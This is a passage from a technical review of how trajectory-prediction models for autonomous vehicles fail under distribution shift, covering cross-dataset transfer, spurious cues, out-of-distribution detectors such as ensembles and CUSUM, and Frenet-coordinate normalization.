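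Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023), in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*, tested forecasters on road shapes missing from their training data. They grouped about 245,000 scenes from the first Argoverse dataset into ten clusters using 21 features, such as how sharply the lane bends. They trained and validated the forecasters on seven clusters and tested them on the other three. The final error of HiVT, a Transformer forecaster, rose from 1.21 m on the familiar clusters to 1.38 m on the unfamiliar ones. The error of a much simpler baseline, "NN + MAP", rose from 1.39 m to 3.75 m. This baseline is presumably the nearest-neighbour method that comes with Argoverse, which reuses the futures of the most similar recorded tracks and so has nothing suitable to reuse on an unfamiliar road.

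Harder scenes explain little of HiVT's loss of accuracy. When Ye and colleagues measured positions along the lane's centreline, which makes a bend look like a straight road, HiVT's error on the same clusters was 1.24 m and 1.26 m.

### Cues that only correlate with the future

A forecaster can also reach a low training loss by relying on the wrong evidence. If the recording vehicle often braked near a full car park, a network could learn to predict braking from the number of parked cars. Its forecasts would fail when the car park was empty.

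*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) measures this dependence by removing every irrelevant road user from the input and forecasting the recording vehicle's path again. Five labellers viewed each 20-second Waymo scene and marked every road user whose presence would influence a human driver in the recording vehicle's place. A road user counted as relevant if at least one labeller marked it, and on average only 13% of road users did. If the labels are right, the vehicle's true path would have been the same without the irrelevant road users.

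The deletion made some forecasts worse and others better. For one model, the error fell in 43% of scenes. Averaging the errors would hide most of these changes, so Roelofs and colleagues averaged the absolute change in each scene:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\text{minADE}_i^{\text{deleted}}-\text{minADE}_i^{\text{original}}\big|$$

The models tested were MultiPath++, which is built on LSTMs, and two Transformers. Some versions were trained to forecast only the recording vehicle's trajectory, and others to forecast every road user's, either separately or jointly. Errors are in metres.

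| Model | Type | Mean error before | Mean error after | Average change per scene | Change relative to original error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | LSTM | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 | 37.5% |
| SceneTransformer | Transformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | Transformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 | 25.7% |
| MultiPath++, all road users | LSTM | 0.900 | 0.945 | 0.226 | 25.1% |
| SceneTransformer, all, separately | Transformer | 0.305 | 0.328 | 0.081 | 26.6% |
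| SceneTransformer, all, jointly | Transformer | 0.493 | 0.504 | 0.170 | 34.5% |

The mean error rose by only 2% to 8%, but the average change in a single scene was 25% to 38% of the original error. The error changed by less than 0.1 m in most scenes and by more than a metre in a few. In one of these few, MultiPath++ predicted right turns in the middle of a straight road. In another, SceneTransformer missed the right turn that the vehicle made. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that the models partly infer where a vehicle can drive from the positions of other vehicles, even though the input includes a map.

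Not all of this sensitivity comes from false cues. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted the relevant road users, the average change was 0.145 m. Deleting the same number of irrelevant ones produced an average change of only 0.051 m, so the models do depend more on the road users that matter. Removing all the irrelevant road users also leaves an unusually empty scene, which may itself be out of distribution. The labels also miss some useful evidence, because the labellers did not have to follow chains of influence. In a queue of five cars, they would mark only the car directly ahead, although braking by the front car may show what will happen next.

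The effect of overfitting is better evidence that the model relies on false cues. MultiPath++ began to overfit after 210,000 training steps, and training it for a million steps made it more sensitive to the deletions. But as the training set grew from a tenth of the Waymo data to all of it, the relative change in the version for all road users fell from 37% to 25%. Randomly dropping stationary road users during training reduced that version's average change from 0.226 to 0.183 m and improved its accuracy on the original scenes.

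### What the architecture leaves to the data

Training a forecaster on more recordings does not necessarily improve its predictions on a different dataset. In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) trained three forecasters on Argoverse 2 and tested them on Waymo scenes, then did the reverse. The forecasters were QCNet, with about 7.6 million parameters, Forecast-MAE, with 1.9 million, and their own model, EP ("Everything Polynomial"), with about 0.35 million. EP also uses Transformer attention, so the study compares similar models that differ in how constrained they are.

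QCNet and Forecast-MAE receive tracks and lanes as sequences of points. EP replaces each sequence with a polynomial curve:

$$p(\tau)=\sum_{n=0}^{N}\binom{N}{n}\,\tau^{n}(1-\tau)^{N-n}\,\omega_n,\qquad 0\le\tau\le 1$$

The control points $\omega_n$ are positions in the plane, and the curve starts at the first, ends at the last, and bends towards those in between. EP first appeared in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations* (Yao, Yan and colleagues, 2024). EP represents five seconds of history as a curve of degree 5, so six control points replace 50 recorded positions. It represents lanes as curves of degree 3 and splits long Waymo lanes until each curve fits to within 0.1 m.

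The output is also a curve. For each candidate future, the network predicts a position, a velocity and an acceleration at three and six seconds. Together with the current position, these make 14 numbers, exactly enough to determine the seven control points of a degree-6 curve.

A curve with six control points cannot follow a track's jitter from one tenth of a second to the next, so the network cannot fit its forecasts to that jitter. This representation also removes differences in how densely each dataset samples its lanes. However, EP cannot represent very abrupt motion.

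To make the datasets comparable, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt used five seconds of history, scored the first 4.1 seconds of the forecast, and removed map details that only one dataset provides. They tested two main versions of EP. EP-Q, like QCNet, predicts six paths for every road user and weights their errors equally. EP-F, like Forecast-MAE, predicts six paths for the scored road user and one for each of the others.

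*Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) reports the full errors in both directions. The table shows minFDE in metres for the best of six paths, with the rise from familiar to unfamiliar scenes in brackets.

| Model | Argoverse 2 → Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2 → Waymo | Waymo → Waymo | Waymo → Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.70 | 1.02 (+45%) | 0.70 | 1.21 (+73%) |
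| Forecast-MAE | 0.79 | 1.54 (+94%) | 0.83 | 1.37 (+65%) |
| EP-F | 0.87 | 1.38 (+59%) | 0.82 | 1.33 (+62%) |
| EP-Q | 0.92 | 1.15 (+25%) | 0.80 | 1.20 (+49%) |

When trained on Argoverse 2, the smaller dataset, EP-Q had the highest error on familiar scenes, but its error rose the least on Waymo. When scored on a single predicted path, its error rose 4%, from 2.83 to 2.94 m, making it more accurate on Waymo than QCNet (3.37 m). When scored on the best of six predicted paths, QCNet was still the most accurate on Waymo.

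In the 2024 paper, Yao and colleagues shrank QCNet and Forecast-MAE to about 0.4 and 0.3 million parameters, and EP still transferred better, so EP's small size alone does not explain this result.

The polynomials are also only part of the explanation. When all three models trained only on the scored road user, the error on Waymo rose by 78% for QCNet, 79% for Forecast-MAE and 60% for EP. Training on every road user with equal weight reduced the rise to 45% for QCNet and 25% for EP. In this direction, that change helped more than the polynomials, perhaps because the other road users provide many more examples of motion. Forecast-MAE's approach, which uses only one path for each of the other road users, did not reduce its rise in error.

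All the models transferred poorly from Waymo to Argoverse 2, and QCNet and EP lost more performance than before. Yao, Goehring and Reichardt had expected better transfer because Waymo supplied 472,000 training scenes, compared with 200,000 from Argoverse 2. One of two possible reasons they suggest is that Argoverse 2 tracks are noisier, and a model trained on clean Waymo tracks has not been trained to handle that noise.

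The other possible explanation is that the adjusted Waymo scenes are easier. Waymo's creators selected road users whose motion was hard to predict after 1.1 seconds of history. With five seconds of history, a turn or braking maneuver may already be over when the forecast begins. To check this, Yao and colleagues divided each road user's actual displacement by the distance it would have covered at constant speed. A car travelling at 10 m/s would cover 41 m in 4.1 seconds. If it brakes and ends up 20.5 m ahead and 4.1 m to the side, it scores (0.5, 0.1), whereas a car moving at constant velocity scores (1, 0). With five seconds of history, Waymo's scores were closer to (1, 0). Yao's later dissertation adds that the training settings had been tuned for Argoverse 2. None of these explanations has had a controlled test.

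Each architecture was trained on both datasets and tested on the same scenes, so these figures allow a fairer comparison. The next table shows how much higher the error is when a model is trained on the other dataset.

| Model | Waymo test scenes | Argoverse 2 test scenes |
|---|---|---|
| QCNet | +45% | +73% |
| Forecast-MAE | +85% | +73% |
| EP-F | +68% | +54% |
| EP-Q | +43% | +30% |

For three of the four models, training on the other dataset instead of the one being tested reduces accuracy less on Argoverse 2 scenes than on Waymo scenes. Much of the apparent weakness of Waymo training therefore seems to come from Argoverse 2's harder test scenes. QCNet is the exception, possibly because memory limits forced Yao to restrict how much of each Waymo scene it received in training.

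EP-Q also looks less successful in this comparison. When trained on Argoverse 2, its error on Waymo scenes is 43% higher than when trained on Waymo, compared with 25% in the first table. It still has the smallest increase in error in both columns. This comparison is flawed too, because the models trained on Argoverse 2 learned to forecast six seconds and those trained on Waymo only 4.1.

### Confidence learned from the same recordings

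A forecaster with six weighted paths could spread its probability more evenly when a scene is unfamiliar, but ordinary training does not require this because it adjusts the probabilities only on recorded scenes. Recordings of lane changes, for instance, might include cars that slow down and let another car in, but none that slow down and then speed up again. Agarwal, Fridovich-Keil and Chinchali (2022), in *Robust Forecasting for Robotic Control*, make this argument about probabilistic forecasters in general but do not test it separately.

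A simplified forecaster shows how confidence can even increase away from the data. Suppose it computes the probability that a car goes straight on from the car's speed $v$ in m/s:

$$P(\text{straight})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.4(v-5)}}$$

The recordings cover speeds from 5 to 10 m/s. Over that range, this probability rises from 50% to 88%, which matches what drivers did. At a highway exit, where cars arrive at 20 m/s, the formula gives 99.8%, even if half of them leave the highway.

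The paths also depend on the recordings. Training adjusts the position of only the closest path in each scene, so the six outputs specialise in kinds of motion that were common in the data. Roelofs and colleagues point out that the paths are not guaranteed to cover the plausible maneuvers, and that a model may use several of them for different speeds of the same maneuver. Some of the largest errors in their deletion test occurred when the deletion changed which maneuvers the paths covered. Yao notes that each recording contains only one of the possible futures. A forecaster fitted to the most likely outcome may lead a planner to ignore other possible outcomes.

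On Navarro and colleagues' crowded split, the gap between brier-minFDE and minFDE rose from 0.48 on familiar scenes to 0.54 on unfamiliar ones for Wayformer, and from 0.52 to 0.63 for MTR. This gap is the average of $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability given to the best path, so both models gave that path less probability on unfamiliar scenes. These averages don't show whether the models spread their probability more evenly, as they should, or shifted it to a wrong path. For AutoBot, the gap was 0.69 on both kinds of scene, which is what six equal probabilities would give.

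### The ego vehicle changes the traffic it forecasts

Even with perfect data from the right city, the distribution can shift when a new planner takes over the driving. Other road users respond to the ego vehicle, and in the recordings a human or an earlier version of the software was driving it. If $\pi(a\mid x)$ is the probability that this driver takes action a in situation x, a forecaster that does not receive the ego vehicle's plan learns

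$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,a).$$

Changing the planner changes $\pi$, and therefore $P(y\mid x)$, even if every other driver responds to each action exactly as before.

In a merge, the car behind might yield 90% of the time if the ego vehicle moves over and 10% of the time if it waits. If the recorded drivers moved over in 80% of cases, the car behind yielded in 74% of the recordings (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). With a cautious new planner that moves over in only 20% of cases, the car behind would yield 26% of the time. The forecaster would still predict 74%, and the ego vehicle might keep waiting for a gap that does not open.

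The ego vehicle's driving also affects which situations arise. If it brakes more often than the recorded drivers did, cars will bunch up close behind it more often. The shift is then covariate as well as conditional.

Yao acknowledges this dependence and notes that forecasting before planning is known to make a vehicle overly cautious. Giving the forecaster the ego vehicle's planned action would let it learn $P(y\mid x,a)$ directly, but only for actions that appear in the recordings. The same feedback can invalidate error bounds computed from past forecasts, such as those from conformal prediction.

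None of the experiments described so far measures the size of this effect. In a recorded scene, the other road users move the same way whatever the ego vehicle does. Measuring the effect would require a simulator in which traffic reacts, or fleet data from before and after a change of planner.

### Do LSTMs and Transformers fail differently?

LSTM and Transformer forecasters may fail somewhat differently. Early errors in an LSTM decoder carry into later steps and can lead to states that never occurred in training, but Transformers that build paths piece by piece, such as MoCAR, share this problem. In a Transformer, the attention weights sum to one, so adding or removing road users changes the weight on all the others. This might make Transformers more sensitive to unusually empty or crowded scenes, but direct comparisons don't show a consistent pattern.

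When Ye and colleagues tested forecasters on unfamiliar road shapes, the final error of an LSTM encoder-decoder with map input rose by 7%, compared with 14.5% for HiVT. In metres, the LSTM's error rose more, by 0.31 m against 0.18 m. Its error was already 4.42 m on familiar scenes, far above HiVT's on unfamiliar ones, so its smaller percentage increase is not much of an advantage. LaneGCN, a graph network, had the lowest error of the three on both sets of scenes, and its error rose by only 5%.

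In the deletion test, the LSTM-based MultiPath++ had the largest relative change in error among the models that forecast only the recording vehicle, and the smallest among those trained on all road users. In metres, its error changed most in both groups. But MultiPath++ was also the largest model, with 125 million parameters compared with 42 million for Wayformer and 15 million for SceneTransformer. Deleting distant road users hardly affected Wayformer, but it affected SceneTransformer more. Roelofs and colleagues suspect this is because SceneTransformer uses one coordinate frame for the whole scene.

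The dangerous scenes in SafeShift more than doubled the collision rates of both the recurrent A-VRNN and the Transformer MTR. *Collaborative Trajectory Prediction via Late Fusion* (2026) reports that occlusion, which hides some road users from view, increased displacement errors more for a Transformer than for an LSTM. The LSTM also had lower displacement errors overall for three-second forecasts. But on another measure, TSR, it scored 10% without occlusion, compared with 56% for the Transformer.

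Tests of Transformers alone cannot settle the question. Navarro and colleagues did not include an LSTM in their benchmark. *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer* (2025) found that a Transformer predicted lane changes less accurately when it was trained on data from a different population of drivers, but the two datasets may also have had different time steps, which could have contributed to the lower accuracy.

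The models in all these comparisons differ in more than whether they use an LSTM or a Transformer. Isolating the effect of that choice would require two forecasters with the same inputs, size, output layer and training scenes, each trained several times. So far, the training method has a clearer effect than the architecture. With the same encoder, EP's performance loss from Argoverse 2 to Waymo fell from 60% to 25% when it was trained to forecast every road user instead of one.

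## Can a vehicle tell that its forecast is unreliable?

A vehicle can measure the error of a five-second forecast only after the five seconds have passed, and by then its planner has acted on the forecast. An earlier warning has to rely on indirect evidence, such as disagreement between several models, unusual values inside the network, or errors in slightly older forecasts. A detector from 2026 separates familiar from unfamiliar scenes better than earlier ones on real recordings from new cities and in new weather, but it would still raise too many false alarms to justify an emergency stop. Detectors score much higher on artificially disturbed scenes. Most of this research doesn't test how the vehicle should respond to an alarm.

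### What an AUROC of 0.7 means

A detector gives each scene a score, and the vehicle raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar scenes but also flags more familiar ones. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar scenes caught against the share of familiar scenes wrongly flagged. The area under it equals the probability that a random unfamiliar scene scores higher than a random familiar one, so random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

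At an AUROC of 0.7, the false-alarm rate still depends on the detector's threshold and the shape of its ROC curve. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow two bell curves of equal width. A detector with this AUROC that catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes then flags 82% of familiar ones. If engineers accept false alarms on only 5% of familiar scenes, it catches 18% of unfamiliar ones.

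Real scores may not always follow bell curves. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) reports both AUROC and false alarms for several detectors. The table applies three of these results to 10,000 scenes, assuming 100 are unfamiliar. NGSIM is a set of highway recordings.

| Detector and dataset | AUROC | Familiar scenes flagged at 95% detection | False alarms | Correct alarms |
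|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature density, nuScenes | 0.69 | 65% | 6,435 | 95 |
| Change-point, nuScenes | 0.89 | 31% | 3,069 | 95 |
| Change-point, NGSIM | 0.93 | 24% | 2,376 | 95 |

Even at an AUROC of 0.93, about 96% of the alarms would be false, because familiar scenes are so much more common.

### Disagreement between models

Networks trained separately on similar data tend to agree on familiar scenes and may disagree on unfamiliar ones. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) used this disagreement to build an early warning system in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* Their models learn which path an expert driver would take, so they apply to the ego vehicle's plan, not the motion of other road users.

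Each model k in the ensemble trains on a different random resample of the recordings. Given the scene x, it assigns a probability density $q_k(y\mid x)$ to any candidate plan y. The warning score is the variance of the logarithms across the models:

$$u(y)=\operatorname{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y\mid x)\big]$$

The planner also uses the disagreement directly. Apart from a term that rewards ending near the destination, it chooses

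$$y^*=\arg\max_y\,\min_k\,\log q_k(y\mid x),$$

which is the plan with the best rating from its harshest judge. Suppose three models rate plan A at −1, −1 and −9 and plan B at −4, −4 and −5. Plan A has the better average, but its worst rating is −9, so the pessimistic rule selects plan B. The variance is 14.2 for plan A and 0.2 for plan B.

Filos and colleagues tested the rule on CARNOVEL, a set of unfamiliar driving tasks in the CARLA simulator. The models learned from a rule-based autopilot in one simulated town and then had to drive through roundabouts, over hills, around unusually angled turns and through a busy town. The table shows the share of runs that reached the destination without an infraction.

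| Task | Single model | Ensemble, average rating | Ensemble, worst rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74% | 84% | 87% |
| Hills | 70% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| Roundabouts | 20% | 38% | 42% |
| Busy town | 47% | 65% | 63% |

Both ensemble rules beat the single model on every task, and the differences between the two rules are within the reported uncertainty. Averaging logarithms already penalises a plan to which one model assigns a very low probability, which may be why full pessimism added so little. More than half the roundabout runs still failed under either rule. An optimistic rule that used the best rating succeeded in only 6% of roundabout runs, so having several models is not enough by itself.

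To test the warning, Filos and colleagues collected 50 crashes for each method and examined the score four seconds before impact. The ensemble's variance was a useful sign of the coming crash, whereas the log-likelihood from a single model was not. However, models that share an architecture and most of their data can make the same mistake, and the variance then stays low. Running five models instead of one also takes five times as much computing time.

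### Unfamiliar scenes and large errors

A scene's familiarity does not determine how hard it is to forecast. *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) therefore attaches two separate modules to one forecaster, a modified version of HiVT.

The forecaster's encoder summarises each road user and its surroundings as a vector h of 128 numbers. After training the forecaster as usual, Wiederer and colleagues freeze the encoder and fit a mixture of six Gaussian distributions, q(h), to the vectors from the training scenes. The unfamiliarity score for a new scene is $-\log q(h)$, which is high where training vectors were rare. A separate small network learns to predict the size of the forecast error from the same vector. Together, the mixture and the network add 0.14 ms to the running time, or about 5%.

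On Yandex's Shifts data, where the unfamiliar scenes come from new cities or have rain or snow, the mixture reached an AUROC of 0.568, and a variant of the forecaster with a fixed spread reached 0.593. Earlier scores, including those of two five-model ensembles, ranged from 0.50 to 0.55. However, the ensembles used the models' average confidence instead of the variance that Filos and colleagues proposed. None of these detectors would be very useful for detecting unfamiliar scenes.

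The error-predicting module did far better at its own task, ranking forecasts by their error. Wiederer and colleagues measured this with a retention score like the one in Yandex's competition, but based on distance errors in metres. Lower scores are better, and the module scored 0.232, compared with 0.536 for random ordering and 0.190 for a perfect ranking. Yet its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar scenes was only 0.523, and the mixture ranked errors poorly (0.440), so recognising a new city is evidently a different problem from recognising a bad forecast.

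For a planner, the size of the forecast error matters more than which city the vehicle is in. The error-predicting module's retention score worsened by 23%, from 0.222 on familiar scenes to 0.272 on shifted ones. The forecaster's average error, weighted by the path probabilities, rose by 20%, from 1.03 to 1.23 m. Most of the worse score may therefore reflect larger errors rather than a worse ranking of them. But this shift was mild, and there is no particular reason to expect a module trained on familiar errors to detect a new kind. The module may be more useful in scenes that are hard to forecast but not new, such as Zoox's Las Vegas collision, where a car crept out of a driveway.

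### A change in the stream of errors

Although the error of the current forecast is unknown, the vehicle can measure the errors of older ones. Guo and colleagues treat these errors as a stream and look for the moment when their distribution changes. Their method, CUSUM (cumulative sum), needs a distribution f of errors on familiar scenes and a distribution g of errors after the change. At each step it updates

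$$W_t=\max\left(0,\;W_{t-1}+\log\frac{g(\epsilon_t)}{f(\epsilon_t)}\right),$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is the latest error, and it raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold b. An error more typical of g raises the sum and one more typical of f lowers it. The floor at zero prevents a long quiet drive from building up a large negative balance that would delay the alarm.

Suppose familiar errors average 1 m, unfamiliar ones average 3 m, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m. The logarithm then simplifies to $2(\epsilon_t-2)$. With b = 7 and a change at the fourth error, a run might look like this:

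| Sample | Error (m) | Added to the sum | $W_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.3 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 4 (change) | 3.1 | +2.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.4 | +0.8 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 3.6 | +3.2 | 6.2 |
| 7 | 2.9 | +1.8 | 8.0 (alarm) |

A higher threshold b makes false alarms rarer but delays detection of a real change. In theory, the mean time between false alarms is at least $e^b$ samples, and the detection delay is roughly $b/D$, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of g from f, the average amount that each sample adds after the change. Here D is 2. With b = 7, false alarms are on average at least 1,097 samples apart, or about nine minutes at two samples a second, and the delay is about 3.5 samples. Raising b to 12.8 increases the minimum average time between false alarms to about 50 hours, while the delay grows to only 6.4 samples. But if errors rise only from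 1 to 1.5 m, D falls to 0.125, and detection at the same threshold takes about 102 samples, or 51 seconds.

These guarantees assume that f is correct and that successive errors are independent. Errors on the road are not independent, because forecasts made half a second apart mostly cover the same future. One surprising lane change can therefore produce a run of large errors, even on a familiar street.

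The vehicle must also wait to measure each forecast's error. On nuScenes, Guo and colleagues forecast 12 frames, or six seconds, so the full error of the first bad forecast is available only six seconds after the forecast is made. The published delays count steps in the error stream and do not appear to include this wait. Checking only the first second of each forecast would shorten the wait but would miss errors that develop later.

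Guo and colleagues tested three versions of CUSUM on ApolloScape, a set of urban recordings. With equal false-alarm settings, the average detection delay was three samples when the detector was given the full error distributions from before and after the change, and eight when it was given only their means and variances. Two standard statistical tests took 15 and 50 samples. If nothing is known about the errors after the change, the detector can use the earlier distribution shifted upwards by a chosen minimum amount. If that amount is too large, the detector can miss the change. In a test where errors had risen by 2.5, a detector designed for a rise of 1 raised the alarm, but those designed for 5 and 10 did not.

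Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, address the runs of large errors in ordinary traffic. They found that errors alternate between a low and a high mode. The high mode made up 6% of one forecaster's errors on highways and 42% of another's on city streets. Their detector assigns each error to the more likely mode and keeps a separate sum and threshold for each mode. This raised AUROC from 0.87 to 0.93 for one forecaster and from 0.89 to 0.95 for the other. The detection delay was 8.2 steps when the distribution after the change was known and 12.4 when it was not.

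False alarms remained frequent in that test, at a rate of about 0.035, or one every 29 steps by the paper's definition. In a separate simulation with modes that tended to persist, they came about 2,200 steps apart, or 19 minutes at two steps a second.

Guo and Su's 2026 detector does not need g at all. It groups the errors into blocks, pairs consecutive errors within each block, and measures how far each block's pairs lie from those in the training data. It subtracts a fixed allowance from this distance and accumulates the rest as CUSUM does. Using pairs lets it detect a change in how often the errors switch mode, even if their overall sizes stay the same. It reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93 on three datasets, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 for the mode-aware detector, which had scored higher in the earlier paper.

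These figures are not comparable to the 0.568 on Shifts. In both the 2024 and 2025 experiments, the researchers created the unfamiliar scenes with an attack that slightly alters a vehicle's track to increase the forecast error. In the 2024 tests, the attack raised one forecaster's average error on ApolloScape from 1.68 to 4.15 m. A detector that monitors errors has an advantage on scenes designed to cause large errors. A new city where most forecasts remain good would be a harder test.

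### Forecasting a past that is already known

A vehicle can test its forecasts without waiting for new observations by forecasting motion it has already recorded. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, split the observed track in half and forecast the second half from the first. On the Shifts dataset, they use 12 recorded positions to forecast the next 13.

They keep the forecaster's trained encoder fixed and train a new decoder for this task on familiar scenes. In use, the decoder outputs a probability distribution for the second half of the track, and the loss $\mathcal{L}_{past}$ is the negative log-likelihood of what the road user actually did. The warning score is the length of the gradient of that loss,

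$$S=\lVert\nabla_{h_L}\mathcal{L}_{past}\rVert_2,$$

where $h_L$ is the input to the decoder's last layer. A large S means that a small change in these internal values would have changed the loss a great deal. The original forecasts stay the same, and computing the score takes 3 to 4 ms.

The loss is almost useless as a warning, with an AUROC of 0.51 on Shifts. The gradient reached 0.710, compared with 0.568 for the Gaussian mixture on the same forecaster. The gradient may work better than the loss because it depends more strongly on misplaced confidence. For example, a decoder might predict a position with a standard deviation of 0.5 m and be off by 1 m in one scene, then predict with a standard deviation of 2 m and be off by 2.2 m in another. Leaving out a constant, the loss is 1.3 in both scenes. The gradient with respect to the predicted position, which is the error divided by the variance,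 is 4.0 in the first scene and 0.55 in the second.

De Vita and colleagues also removed certain maneuvers from the first Argoverse dataset before training. The detector then recognised right turns with an AUROC of 0.713, left turns with 0.703 and fast driving with 0.792, compared with 0.610, 0.552 and 0.708 for the best of three standard methods. But these results varied considerably between training runs, and the unfamiliar scenes often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training had not converged after they removed so much data. The reversal is a practical problem because an alarm set for high scores would miss scenes with unusually low ones, and an engineer without examples of the shift cannot know which to expect.

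In a highway simulator, the same score distinguished runs that ended in a collision from safe ones with AUROCs of 0.958 to 0.999. This test measured the score one second before impact, when the vehicles were presumably already in an abnormal position. The collisions were also failures of the driving policy, which are not necessarily forecasting failures. A warning one second before impact also leaves little time to brake. At 50 km/h, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 14 m to stop, which is the distance it would cover in that second without braking. At 100 km/h, it needs about 55 m to stop but is only 28 m from impact.

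### After the alarm

The right response to an alarm depends on how often the alarm is wrong. If a detector with an AUROC of 0.7 flags 5% of familiar scenes, and one scene in a hundred is unfamiliar, the bell-curve calculation gives about 27 false alarms for every correct one. At that ratio, slowing slightly, leaving a larger gap or saving the recording for later training might still be worthwhile. Hard braking would not be, since it can cause a rear-end collision. The vehicle could also switch to a simple rule-based forecast.

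Guo and colleagues propose returning control to a human driver, but a driverless taxi has no one at the wheel, and even an attentive driver needs time to react. Filos and colleagues tested a version of handover in CARNOVEL. When the ensemble's variance exceeded a threshold, their system requested a demonstration and updated its models from it. Success on the hardest tasks rose with the number of demonstrations. However, the simulator's autopilot supplied the demonstrations in place of a human, so the test did not measure reaction time. Filos and colleagues also warn that such updates can make a network forget what it had learned.

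The later studies do not settle how a vehicle should respond when it detects an unreliable forecast. Wiederer and colleagues describe how a planner could use their scores as an open question, and Guo and Su's 2025 paper leaves safe fallback maneuvers to future work. After an alarm, Guo and Su's detector resets its sums to zero and resumes monitoring, which lets it detect another change but does not show that the forecasts are reliable again. The pessimistic planning rule avoids part of this problem because it needs no threshold and applies at every step, but it can only choose among plans that the models can rate.

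### An attacker who also avoids the alarm

Tests of the change-point detectors included attacks, but those attacks aimed only to increase the forecast error. A more capable attacker would look for the largest error that keeps the detector's score below its threshold, and none of the tests described here includes such an attacker. The detectors from Wiederer and colleagues and from De Vita and colleagues were tested on natural shift but not against attacks.

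In the CUSUM example, errors of 2 m add nothing to the sum, so an attacker could double the usual error indefinitely without raising an alarm. If the sum is at zero, a single error of up to 5.5 m would also raise no alarm, and one such error at the wrong moment may be enough to cause a collision. The theoretical guarantee does not rule this out. It holds even if the change begins at the least favourable moment, but only if the errors that follow come from a distribution sufficiently different from f.

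The gradient score would constrain an attacker in another way, because the altered track would have to look predictable halfway through and still mislead the forecaster about what comes next. With a copy of the network, an attacker could search for such tracks by adding the score to the attack's objective as a penalty. Only an experiment can show how large an error the attacker could still cause.

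## Which methods reduce the loss on unfamiliar scenes?

Training on recordings from the new place reduces error more than changing the forecaster does. In *STraj*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained HPNet, a recent forecaster, in Pittsburgh and tested it in Miami, where the best of its six predicted paths ended an average of 3.89 m from the true position. Measuring positions along the lane reduced this error to 3.12 m. Having the forecaster train itself on Miami scenes reduced it to 2.25 m, and ordinary training on Miami recordings reduced it to 1.35 m. Methods that use no data from the new place often improve accuracy there by only a few per cent, and each suits a particular kind of shift.

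### Straightening the road

Besides describing a track as a polynomial curve, a forecaster can measure it relative to the lane. Frenet coordinates replace x and y positions on fixed axes with a car's distance along the lane's centreline, s, and its distance to one side of it, d.

A map stores the centreline as a chain of points $p^1, p^2, \dots$ joined by straight segments. To convert a car's position $x_t$, the method of Ye and colleagues finds the matching point $\tilde{x}_t$ on the centreline, which lies on segment J, and adds up the length of the chain to that point:

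$$s_t=\sum_{j=2}^{J}\lVert p^j-p^{j-1}\rVert+\lVert\tilde{x}_t-p^J\rVert$$

It then subtracts the value for the first recorded position, so every track starts at s = 0. The sideways distance d is the gap between $x_t$ and $\tilde{x}_t$, and its sign shows the side of the lane.

Suppose road A bends left with a radius of 100 m, and road B bends right with a radius of 30 m. On each road, a car stays half a metre to the left of the centreline and advances 10 m along it every second.

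| Time | Position on road A (x, y) | Position on road B (x, y) | Frenet position on both (s, d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| 1 s | (9.9, 1.0) | (10.0, −1.2) | (10, 0.5) |
| 2 s | (19.8, 2.5) | (18.9, −6.0) | (20, 0.5) |

After two seconds, the two cars are 8.6 m apart in x-y coordinates, but their tracks are identical in Frenet coordinates. A forecaster trained only on gentle bends therefore receives a familiar input on the sharp bend.

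The conversion also removes the road's curvature, which can help predict braking. At 10 m/s, road A requires a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s² and road B one of 3.3 m/s², so the driver on road B is more likely to brake. A forecaster cannot anticipate this unless it receives the curvature in some other form. The method therefore suits a covariate shift in road shape, as long as drivers behave much the same on every shape.

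Ye and colleagues withheld some road shapes from training and found that Frenet coordinates reduced the final error on them by 9% for HiVT, 8% for WIMP and 3% for LaneGCN. On familiar shapes, the error of these three models rose by at most 2.4%. For the nearest-neighbour baseline, Frenet coordinates reduced the error by 46% on unfamiliar roads but raised it by 24% on familiar ones.

The benefit is less consistent between cities. Zhang and colleagues retested the method with its published code to compare it with their own. For forecasters trained in Pittsburgh and tested in Miami, the retested method reduced the final error by 20% for HPNet and 24% for LaneGCN. For those trained in Miami and tested in Pittsburgh, LaneGCN's error fell by only 3% and HPNet's rose by 5%. Miami and Pittsburgh also differ in how many road users and lane segments a typical scene contains, and straightening the lanes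 does not remove that difference.

### Training a forecaster to ignore false cues

Using Frenet coordinates requires an engineer to know in advance which feature will change, whereas causal or invariant training has to find the cues that stay predictive in every setting.

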